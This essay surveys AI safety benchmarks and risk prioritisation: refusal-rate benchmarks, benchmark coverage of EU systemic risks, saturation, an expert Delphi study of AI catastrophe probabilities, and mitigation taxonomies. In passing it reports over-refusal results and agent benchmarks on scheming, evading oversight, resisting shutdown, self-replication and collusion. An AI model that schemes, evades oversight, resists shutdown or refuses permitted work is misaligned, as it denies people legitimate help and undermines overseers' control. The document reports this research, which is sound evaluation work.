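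GPT-4o also graded the answers, with separate instructions for each category. A refusal scored 1, an ambiguous answer 0.5, and an answer that helped with the request 0, even if the model added an ethical warning. The grades agreed well with human grades (kappa 0.86).

The first results are out of date because developers have since replaced the 22 models tested. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of the prompts, and DBRX Instruct refused 15%. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a shrinking share of the requests covered by OpenAI's own policy, from above 60% to below 40%. Even the Claude 3 models refused less than 20% of requests for advice in regulated fields such as law and medicine.

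That last result may partly reflect useful answers. AIR 2024 leaves out conditions such as OpenAI's exception for advice that a professional reviews, so a benchmark built on the taxonomy leaves them out too. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything isn't ideal, and that they test a model as if it were the whole system, whereas a real product may include human checks.

*AILuminate* (2025), a later safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses its own list of hazards instead of AIR-Bench's, with broader headings such as violent crimes and hate. It has 24,000 newly written prompts, half of which MLCommons keeps confidential so that developers can't tune their models to the test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) adjusts AIR-Bench scores for how often people raise each subject in real chatbot conversations.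 Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hate and toxicity prompts. After the adjustment, the estimated rate of unrefused requests was about six times as high for hate and toxicity as for self-harm.

### Popular benchmarks against the EU's list

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do). In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to these 22 capabilities and propensities.

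The questions came from six benchmarks. The largest was MMLU, which has exam questions on 57 subjects, followed by BBQ, a test of social bias. A question could belong to several categories. The team had experts label 597 questions, compared three language models with the experts, and used the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the full set. Its agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

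About 105,000 questions counted as tests of hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), 56,000 as tests of discriminatory bias and 36,000 as tests of reliability. Only 31 concerned offensive cyber capabilities, and only 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and conflict or failed coordination between AI systems.

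The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. Prandi and colleagues selected five that large developers often cite in public reports, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the six test knowledge or reasoning, and exam questions are unlikely to measure whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The audit is good evidence that the benchmarks developers publicised most in 2025 provided little information about loss of control, but it does little to support the paper's broader conclusion that no standardised method existed for detecting these capabilities.

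### How the taxonomy changes the gap

Other taxonomies classify the same five empty categories differently. The second column of the table below follows Prandi and colleagues' mapping from the 22 categories to the four systemic risks. The third column is an illustrative mapping to the MIT subdomains.

| Category with no questions | Under the four EU risks | Under the 24 MIT subdomains |
|---|---|---|
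| Evading human oversight | Loss of control: 844 questions | Dangerous capabilities: up to 690 questions |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Loss of control: 844 questions | Dangerous capabilities: up to 690 questions |
| Automated AI research | Loss of control: 844 questions | Dangerous capabilities: up to 690 questions |
| Collusion between AI systems | Not assigned to any risk | Multi-agent risks: 0 questions |
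| Conflict or failed coordination between AI systems | Not assigned to any risk | Multi-agent risks: 0 questions |

An auditor would report five gaps using the 22 categories but none using the four systemic risks. Under the MIT taxonomy, three of the five gaps would no longer show, because they fall in a subdomain that also includes cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, and the other two would merge into one. The auditor would also report new gaps, because the MIT taxonomy has subdomains, such as environmental harm, that the EU categories lack.

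Broad categories can also make coverage look better than it is. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 fall under "misalignment with human intent", and Prandi and colleagues found that most of these are exam questions about ethical theories. They report 88% coverage for harmful manipulation, but only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, directly concern manipulating or deceiving people. Most of the rest are included because the team counted hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. The 88% is also a sum across categories, so a question that tests two of them is counted twice.

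*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the four systemic risks make almost no reference to fundamental rights. An audit based on these risks could therefore find no gaps even if nobody tested models for leaks of personal data.

A few researchers have used the MIT taxonomy for audits of this kind. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines OpenAI's safety policy rather than its benchmarks, and maps the risks the policy prioritises for evaluation to the taxonomy's 24 subdomains. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used the Repository to link benchmarks to specific harms, and those harms to the four EU risks. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items selected from 19 public benchmarks.

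Emmerson and colleagues found enough public material to score every model on all four risks, including CBRN weapons and loss of control. This suggests that the gaps reported in *Bench-2-CoP* were mainly gaps in six popular benchmarks. But they kept only the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence, so their selection can't show which of the 24 subdomains lack tests. No one seems to have counted the benchmark items in every MIT subdomain yet.

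### Why a category can be empty

A risk may go untested simply because nobody has written a test for it. AIR-Bench tests automated decision-making, which none of the earlier benchmarks audited in its paper covered. Risks that nobody has anticipated are harder to cover. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test known risks with predetermined prompts or triggers. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of known risks, and only two are designed to find entirely unforeseen behaviour.

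Other risks can't be tested on a model alone. No set of prompts can establish whether governments regulate AI badly or whether AI has increased inequality, because both depend on institutions and markets. A full audit of safety benchmarks against the MIT taxonomy would therefore probably find none for most of the six socioeconomic and environmental subdomains.

Some technical risks also depend on the whole product. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list three ways that personal data can leak, including contamination between customers who share a service. They have tests for the other two but none for contamination, which they leave blank in their audit template. A blank is more informative than a zero in a table of prompts because the reader can see that someone considered the problem.

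**Tests may also exist in another form.** Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that can use tools and take actions. Several address categories that were empty in *Bench-2-CoP*:

- RepliBench has 86 tasks on self-replication, such as copying a model's weights and obtaining computing power.
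- AgentMisalignment measures whether agents avoid oversight or resist shutdown.
- ColludeBench and Colosseum look for collusion between agents, for instance over prices or the allocation of hospital resources.

A count of prompts would also miss expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a system misbehave. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo, but they left these out because they wanted to know what the public could check. That purpose is reasonable, but it means the audit measures only public evidence of testing.

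These explanations call for different responses. If a test is missing, someone has to write it. Measuring inequality requires economic data, and a confidential evaluation has to be published or shown to an outside inspector. An audit would be more useful if it gave the likely reason beside each empty category.

### Many items can still make a poor test

Hallucination had the most questions in *Bench-2-CoP*, but over 80% came from MMLU, where the classifier treated an ordinary wrong answer as a hallucination. Fewer than 1% came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit falsehoods. BBQ supplied 96% of the bias questions, so the bias results depend on one team's choice of nine protected characteristics and its mostly Western view of stereotypes.

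A large set of well-designed test items can also mislead if researchers present them in only one way. Galdon Clavell and colleagues report published results for an early version of GPT-4 that had personal email addresses in its context. The model revealed none of them when asked directly, 51% after seeing one example of a disclosure, and 84% after seeing three. A test with only direct requests would have given it a perfect score. Li and colleagues describe a change with the opposite effect, in which removing one tool from an agent cut its rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

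Emmerson and colleagues tested this more systematically by rewording each request, changing its tone or framing, asking the model to reconsider, and placing the request in a realistic workplace scenario. They compared each model's average score with a worst-case score, which uses only the lowest result for each item. The worst-case scores were about 15 to 37 points lower than the averages. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, 74 and 72, but worst-case scores of 53 and 36.

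Some of that fall is unavoidable, since the lowest of several results can't exceed their average. The rewriting also changed what some items tested. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of rewritten items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. The differences between models are therefore better evidence than the size of the fall.

Benchmarks can also rank the same models differently on safety. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks covering misuse, hidden malicious instructions and breaking rules to achieve goals. Agreement between the rankings, measured with Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), which is no better than chance. Because the benchmarks cover different risks, each ranking could still be correct for the risks it covers, but the low agreement is a good reason not to combine them into one safety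 score. Even two benchmarks with the same type of score may not be comparable. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, finds that metrics with the same familiar name often have incompatible definitions.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly, near the top of the range anyone has achieved, that it can no longer separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 widely used language-model benchmarks, most of them tests of general ability. They compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

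R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on one assumption. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, the researchers calculate the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of items. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 95% and 94% on a test of 10,000 questions. Treating it as a test of 100 questions gives a saturation of 0.91, but using all 10,000 gives less than 0.001. When the researchers checked their results using full test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their order changed little. The ranking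 of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no sign that private test data prevents saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, however, which is too few to settle whether confidential prompts like MLCommons' prevent it. Private data may also make scores more trustworthy, even if they eventually converge.

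If every leading model passes a valid safety test, this saturation may mean that developers have solved that particular problem, and they can keep the test to catch regressions. But an auditor could mistake thousands of easy items for strong coverage when models still fail harder versions of the same request.

### What a score leaves out

According to McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), a benchmark can be unreliable if people have trouble understanding its evidence. Emmerson and colleagues found some evidence of this trouble when they asked 21 people to explore their online dashboard of results. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. This was a small convenience sample, and participants reported their own understanding, so the real difficulty could be greater.

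Part of the problem is how benchmarks score models. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. They also found that 68% use isolated, single-turn exchanges, although people often reach harmful answers over a longer conversation. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish harms by severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity levels. On most safety benchmarks, a model that fails one item by writing an insult therefore gets the same score as a model that fails one by helping with a weapon.

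## Adding likelihood and severity

The Repository records that a framework mentions a risk, but not how likely the risk is, how much damage it would do, or whether it makes other risks worse. A benchmark that counts every failure equally has the same weakness.

The simplest way to weight a risk is by its expected harm, or probability times damage. With invented figures, three risks might compare like this:

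| Risk | Frameworks that mention it | Chance in five years | Damage if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot insults customers | 50 | 90% | $10 million | $9 million |
| Criminals use cloned voices for fraud | 25 | 50% | $1 billion | $500 million |
| An AI-assisted attack shuts down a banking network | 5 | 2% | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The insults rank first by mentions and last by expected harm. But the ranking by expected harm depends on how accurate its estimates are. If the chance of the banking attack were 0.2% instead of 2%, its expected harm would fall to $200 million and fraud would come first. Researchers can't estimate the probability of rare disasters from past cases, so they have to ask people or build models.

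### How the Delphi study worked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study to weight the Repository's 24 subdomains. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round they see the group's answers and reasons, and can change their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and the results were published in June 2026. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the authors state that it did not influence the data or the analysis.

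To qualify as an expert, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team emailed people from a database it had compiled and asked participants to nominate colleagues. It invited 826 people in these two ways, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks, so there is no response rate for them. The final panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds.

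According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk managers from large companies, university researchers, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Among members who gave their region, 79% were from North America or Europe and 1% from Africa.

Experts rated only the subdomains they said they knew about. Lack of transparency had the most raters (163) and environmental harm the fewest (34). For each subdomain they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which are below.

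| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
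| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current practices and add no new mitigations for AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies.

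The team averaged the experts' probabilities for each level and calculated each risk's mean severity on the scale from 1 to 5.

### What the panel concluded

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The five with the highest mean severity were:

| Risk | Experts in the subject | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
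|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

With pragmatic mitigations, the panel still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Three of them are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The panel gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

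These results look very different from a count of how many frameworks mention each risk. Only 21% of the Repository's frameworks mention competitive dynamics, while 60% mention cyberattacks and weapons, yet the panel gave the two categories the same mean severity.

The order of the top five means little, because their scores differ by only 0.05 points. The count of 18 is also approximate. The interval for false information extends below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% threshold.

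Mean severity is also a poor substitute for expected harm, because it treats the steps between levels as equal when the damage grows enormously from one level to the next. Suppose one risk is certain to cause a severe financial loss. Its mean severity is 4, and its expected loss is at most $10 billion. Another risk has an 80% chance of a substantial loss and a 20% chance of a catastrophic one. Its mean severity is lower:

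(0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 5) = 3.4

But its expected loss is at least 0.2 × $100 billion, or $20 billion.

The choice of measure affects which risks rank highest. The panel estimated about a 17% chance of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue their own goals under business as usual, well above its estimate for false information, but false information made the top five because its mean severity was higher. Ranking by the probability of catastrophe is better suited to readers who are mainly worried about the worst outcomes.

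The figures for "all 24 risks" apparently include AI welfare, although none of the ten kinds of harm covers harm to AI systems. The team told experts to adapt the human rights column, but they found this difficult, so the team left AI welfare out of its main charts. A claim about 23 risks would therefore have been safer.

The panel judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people affected by AI even if they don't use it) the most vulnerable. Their median ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that provide computing power and data were the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks. The most vulnerable sectors were information, finance and national security.

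The panel gave its highest responsibility ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies). Only nine panellists worked at leading AI companies and 12 in government, together about 9% of those who named a type of employer, so the panel was mostly assigning responsibility to other people.

The responsibility scale combined whether an actor should address a risk, whether it can, and whether it contributes to the harm. One panellist objected that calling governance actors responsible for AI fraud was like calling judges responsible for crime. Under this definition, a high score for governments could mean that they ought to act or that they helped cause the problem. Asking about these separately would have distinguished the two.

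### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means

A risk counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level on any of the ten kinds of harm, so two very different dangers can have the same percentage. Suppose one risk has a 9% chance of causing $100 billion in losses, a 0.5% chance of killing a million people and a 0.5% chance of ending democracy worldwide. Another has an 8% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of each of the other two outcomes. If the outcomes don't overlap, both risks have a 10% chance of catastrophe, but most people would prioritize the second.

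The outcomes aren't equally bad either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths than to one million. Treating a million deaths as equal to $100 billion would also value each life at $100,000, while US regulators value a life at millions of dollars.

The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each spent a year out of work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. The scale also has a gap between severe and catastrophic losses. After pilot tests, the team raised the lower limit for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but it left the upper limit for a severe loss at $10 billion. The same panellist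 asked how to rate a loss between the two.

The published scale doesn't specify whether the damage has to come from one event or can accumulate over five years. At least one commenter seems to assume that it accumulates, describing AI scams as already above "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", which is $100 billion over five years. An expert who thinks this way would put the chance of catastrophe from fraud near 100%, while one who imagines a single enormous scam might put it near zero. Their average would be about 50%, which is far from either expert's estimate.

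This ambiguity also affects the comparison with other industries. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson says that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable. The study makes a similar argument and cites American guidelines for dam safety. But engineers usually apply such limits to one dam or one reactor, not to an industry's total damage worldwide. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, so it would count as a catastrophe every year if deaths from separate crashes were added together. A 10% chance of a single AI disaster killing a million people would be intolerable by almost any standard, but it's much less clear that a 10% chance of $100 billion in scattered losses would be.

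An average also hides disagreement. A panel's mean is 10% whether everyone answers 10% or one expert in five answers 50% and the rest answer zero. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophes were, particularly for misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare. The 95% intervals show how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how widely the experts' answers varied. The team has published its data, so other researchers could calculate the medians.

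### Why nobody should add the probabilities

Adding 18 probabilities of at least 10% gives at least 180%, which is impossible. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − (1 − 0.1)^18 ≈ 0.85

But the risks aren't independent, because one disaster can belong to several categories. If terrorists made a biological weapon with a hastily released and poorly regulated model, an expert could reasonably count the attack under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons. MIT Sloan warns against combining the figures for this reason in its press release, and Saeri and colleagues note that they never asked for the chance of at least one catastrophe. Taken at face value, their results imply only that this chance is at least 21.5%, the highest single figure.

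Panellists also rated causes in different ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to other harms. Another rated lack of transparency low, reasoning that it did little harm in itself because its effects belonged under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable, but if many experts answered like this, the results for the two subdomains aren't comparable. The Domain Taxonomy puts causes and outcomes on one list, so a survey based on it has this problem too.

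Different groups of experts rated different risks, so comparing two risks also partly compares the people who rated them. The 34 experts who rated environmental harm may be more or less worried in general than the 120 who rated dangerous capabilities. When all 272 experts chose up to three top concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. Comparing two risks using only the experts who rated both would remove some of this bias.

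### Criticism, and how accurate experts are

The study has drawn little public criticism so far. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo left the only comment. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them as people built it into everything. The thread shows no reply from the authors. A copy of the post on the forum LessWrong had no comments by late August 2026.

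Grilo's question is a good one, but the study doesn't provide an answer. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic rise in inequality is 11% with AI and 10% without it. An expert could report 11%, because AI would be involved, or 1%, because that is what AI adds. Only the 1% measures what a government could gain by regulating AI. This ambiguity may help explain why the estimate for environmental harm stayed above 10% even with mitigations. One panellist said this harm was already severe without AI, though AI added a significant part.

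Panellists raised the problem too. One gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that is less accurate for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The panellist asked whether to count all the resulting deaths as harm or to compare them with deaths under the likely alternative, which might be an expensive blood test that those patients couldn't get. A follow-up survey could ask for two probabilities, one with AI and one without.

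The authors describe their figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and use 10% only as a reference level. They concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects. They still preferred specialists to general forecasters because they thought telling 24 technical risks apart required specialist knowledge.

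There is some evidence that this choice raised the figures. Saeri and colleagues cite research on long-range forecasts, which found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) do. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 in forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They aren't directly comparable with the Delphi results, because the threshold in one tournament was about 800 million deaths, not one million.

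The authors also say that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, but this is weak support. The Metaculus question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its death threshold is a thousand times lower than the study's and its financial threshold is twice as high, so it's unclear whether its probability should be higher or lower.

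If experts and superforecasters disagree, at least one group must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Neither group has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, and a good record on elections or even on AI capabilities is only indirect evidence that they can. If experts are well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. The study's forecasts will be a poor test of this even in 2030, because so many of them overlap. A better test would be to ask the same panel dozens of narrower questions about the next year, such as how much money people will report losing to voice-cloning scams, and score the answers.

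### Models built from scenarios

Instead of asking for one probability, a researcher can divide a scenario into steps and estimate each one. Suppose that 200 criminal groups attack hospitals over a certain period, each has a 1% chance of success without AI, and a successful attack costs $500 million. The expected damage is:

200 × 0.01 × $500 million = $1 billion

If AI doubles the chance of success, the expected damage is $2 billion, of which AI has added $1 billion. These figures are invented, but a real model would also let researchers answer Grilo's question directly, and two experts who disagreed about the total could find the step they disagreed about.

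Researchers can test some of these steps. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Using a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. That result is out of date because today's models are far more capable, but a similar exercise could measure how much they help.

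*Dark Speculation* is mainly about a harder problem: people can't assign a probability to an event nobody has thought of. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past events covers just the first group. Carpenter and colleagues therefore propose a repeated process in which one team writes detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. Each repetition moves more catastrophes from the third group to the second and gives them an estimated probability and cost.

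They advise keeping the writers and underwriters independent. This seems wise, because a detailed story feels more convincing even though every added detail makes it less probable.

The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. The total loss X by time t is the sum of the losses Z from each event so far, where N(t) is the number of events:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

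If events happen at a constant average rate r, and each loss is independent of the others and of the number of events, then:

expected loss = r × t × average loss per event

chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−rt)

With a rate of one event every 50 years, the chance of at least one event in five years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The expected loss over those five years is $15 billion if the average loss per event is $150 billion, and $300 billion if it is $3 trillion. Both risks would rate as roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe on the Delphi scale, although one has 20 times the expected loss of the other.

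Constant rates are unrealistic for a technology that changes every few months, and one AI disaster could make others more likely. Carpenter and colleagues call the basic model simplistic and extend it. They also accept that no such process can remove uncertainty about catastrophes nobody has imagined.

### Asking insurers to cost a disaster

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose a practical version of this, based on an American terrorism insurance programme. They were responding partly to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which led the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve to meet leading banks in April 2026. The Delphi panel finished its last round five months before that meeting, so its estimate for cyberattacks may already be out of date.

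Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to share extreme losses between insurers and the government. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and has insurers assume the provider restores service within a week. Insurers estimate their losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much the government would have to pay.

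All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want the US government to run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that insurers already know how to estimate the cost of many of the consequences, since a power cut or an epidemic does much the same damage whether or not AI helped cause it.

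This would give better estimates of damage than a five-level scale, because every insurer would estimate the cost of the same event. But it wouldn't be enough to rank risks, because the terrorism exercise, as the essay describes it, estimates what an attack would cost but not how likely it is. The essay also argues that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less emphasis to implausible disasters. That would require insurers to estimate probabilities too, as *Dark Speculation* proposes.

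Insurers may be reluctant to do so. EconoFact reports that they are often not confident about covering large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data on past incidents. A reader of the essay objected that insurers had already refused to underwrite the risk and that nobody can insure what they can't quantify. The essay answers that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in late 2001, and a market for terrorism insurance now exists across the United States.

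The exercise would also miss harms that nobody insures. An insurer can estimate claims for damaged buildings and interrupted business, but authoritarian lock-in doesn't produce a claim. Two of the five risks the Delphi panel rated most severe, power centralisation and false information, would be hard to cost this way. For those, expert judgement may be the only source of weights for some time, and it would be more useful if experts estimated deaths, financial losses and political harm separately.

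Coverage would also be slow. At one scenario a year from 2027, the government would need until 2050 to cost one disaster for each of the 24 subdomains. It would have to choose which to cost first, and the Delphi results, despite their problems, are a reasonable basis for that choice.

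## Matching risks to mitigations

An organisation that has ranked its risks still has to decide what to do about them. The relation between risks and mitigations is many-to-many, so a table with one mitigation beside each risk would be incomplete. For example, a developer's incident-reporting system can help with fraud, privacy leaks and unreliable models. Fraud calls for action by both the company that sells a voice-cloning tool and the bank that moves the victim's money.

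Fully matching risks to mitigations would need a grid with a row for every risk and a column for every kind of action. With the Repository's 24 subdomains as rows and the 23 kinds of action in MIT's first mitigation taxonomy as columns, the grid would have 552 cells. A tick would mean that the action is relevant to the risk, but not that it helps much.

Several ticks don't necessarily add up to good protection either. With invented figures, suppose a voice-cloning company blocks 50% of attempted frauds, banks stop 40% of the attempts that get past it, and wary relatives refuse 30% of the rest. The share of attempts that succeed is:

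(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21

If the criminals switch to a downloadable model that blocks nothing, the share doubles to 0.42, but the grid still has three ticks for fraud.

### The evidence scan of December 2025

The MIT team first collected mitigations in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a rapid evidence scan of 13 documents from 2023 to 2025. The documents include the *International AI Safety Report*, the US list of generative AI risks, a draft of the EU's code of practice and a California bill. The team extracted 831 mitigations and sorted 815 of them into 23 subcategories, leaving 16 that didn't fit any.

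| Category | Subcategories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 7 | Board oversight; protection for whistleblowers |
| Technical and security | 4 | Model alignment; content safety controls |
| Operational process | 6 | Testing and auditing; staged deployment |
| Transparency and accountability | 6 | Incident reporting; user rights and recourse |

Governance and oversight accounts for 248 mitigations, or 30%, and all 13 documents include at least one. As with risk entries, though, a few long documents account for much of the total. The US list supplied 203 mitigations and a 2023 UK government paper supplied 170, together 45% of the database, while the California bill supplied ten.

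The team also recorded whether each document linked its mitigations to risks. Adding up the mitigations in each group of documents gives these totals:

| Link to risks in the source document | Documents | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 7 | 539 |
| Implicit in the wording | 2 | 221 |
| None | 4 | 71 |

A framework of controls by Eisenberg and colleagues, one of the explicit sources, matches a system for validating alignment to the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. The UK paper is an implicit source. It proposes "Model Evaluation of Dangerous Capabilities", from which a coder can infer the intended risk. The *International AI Safety Report* has no explicit or implicit links between risks and mitigations, so a coder would have to supply them.

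About two-thirds of the mitigations come from documents labelled as explicitly linking mitigations to risks. This is a better starting point than the risk entries provided for classifying causes. But the label describes the whole document rather than each mitigation, and an explicit link may only reflect the authors' opinion that an action should help.

The authors call the taxonomy preliminary. They chose well-known documents by judgement, screened them informally, and drew mostly on institutions and authors in the US, the EU and the UK. They also found that documents use "red teaming" and "risk management" to mean different actions, carried out by different people, so two organisations that promise red teaming may mean different things.

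Language models were little help in extracting mitigations because they sometimes invented, merged or omitted them. They were more useful for suggesting categories, since a person reviewed every suggestion.

### The AI Risk Mitigation Repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page presents the much larger successor, released in 2026. This time the team searched systematically, screening more than 12,000 records. It also asked 104 experts for suggestions, which added 90 documents. The team included 47 documents published between 2018 and 2026, about half of them from 2025, and extracted 2,206 mitigations.

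The 2025 taxonomy mixed developers' aims, such as "model alignment", with ways of influencing what people do, such as "risk disclosure". The new taxonomy separates the two by classifying each mitigation on a *domain* axis, for what it aims to achieve, and an *instrument* axis, for how it brings about change. For instance, a company that labels its synthetic speech and a law that requires such labels have the same aim but use different instruments. The team formed these categories by repeatedly regrouping the mitigations, and revised them after feedback from 45 experts.

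Each mitigation also has a code from four existing taxonomies:

- **AI actor:** who carries out the mitigation
- **AI lifecycle stage:** when they carry it out
- **AI risk addressed:** which risk it is meant to reduce
- **Risk management function:** which stage of managing a risk it supports

In 2025 the team tried to organise its whole taxonomy by each of these four in turn, but kept only parts of the lifecycle structure. Recording the four separately is an improvement, because a regulator can now look up actions by actor and an engineer can look up the same actions by stage. The team used language models to help assign the codes and checked the results against those of human reviewers.

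Users can filter the database by risk and by actor to see where proposals are common or scarce, but the results depend on which documents were included. In the 2025 scan, seven of the 13 titles refer to frontier AI, general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence, and those seven documents supplied 54% of the mitigations. A collection like that will probably hold many proposals for developers of large models and few for banks or schools, whether or not banks and schools have less to do. The 2026 collection is broader, but it excludes documents about a single sector, a single type of AI system or a single risk. The Repository also leaves out specialist literature.

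The number of mitigations counted for each risk also depends on how coders treat general measures. An incident-reporting system could count towards all 24 subdomains or none, and either choice could change which risks appear neglected.

The release includes PRIMER, a proposed standard for describing mitigations consistently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recommends that developers and deployers use it to report their mitigations.

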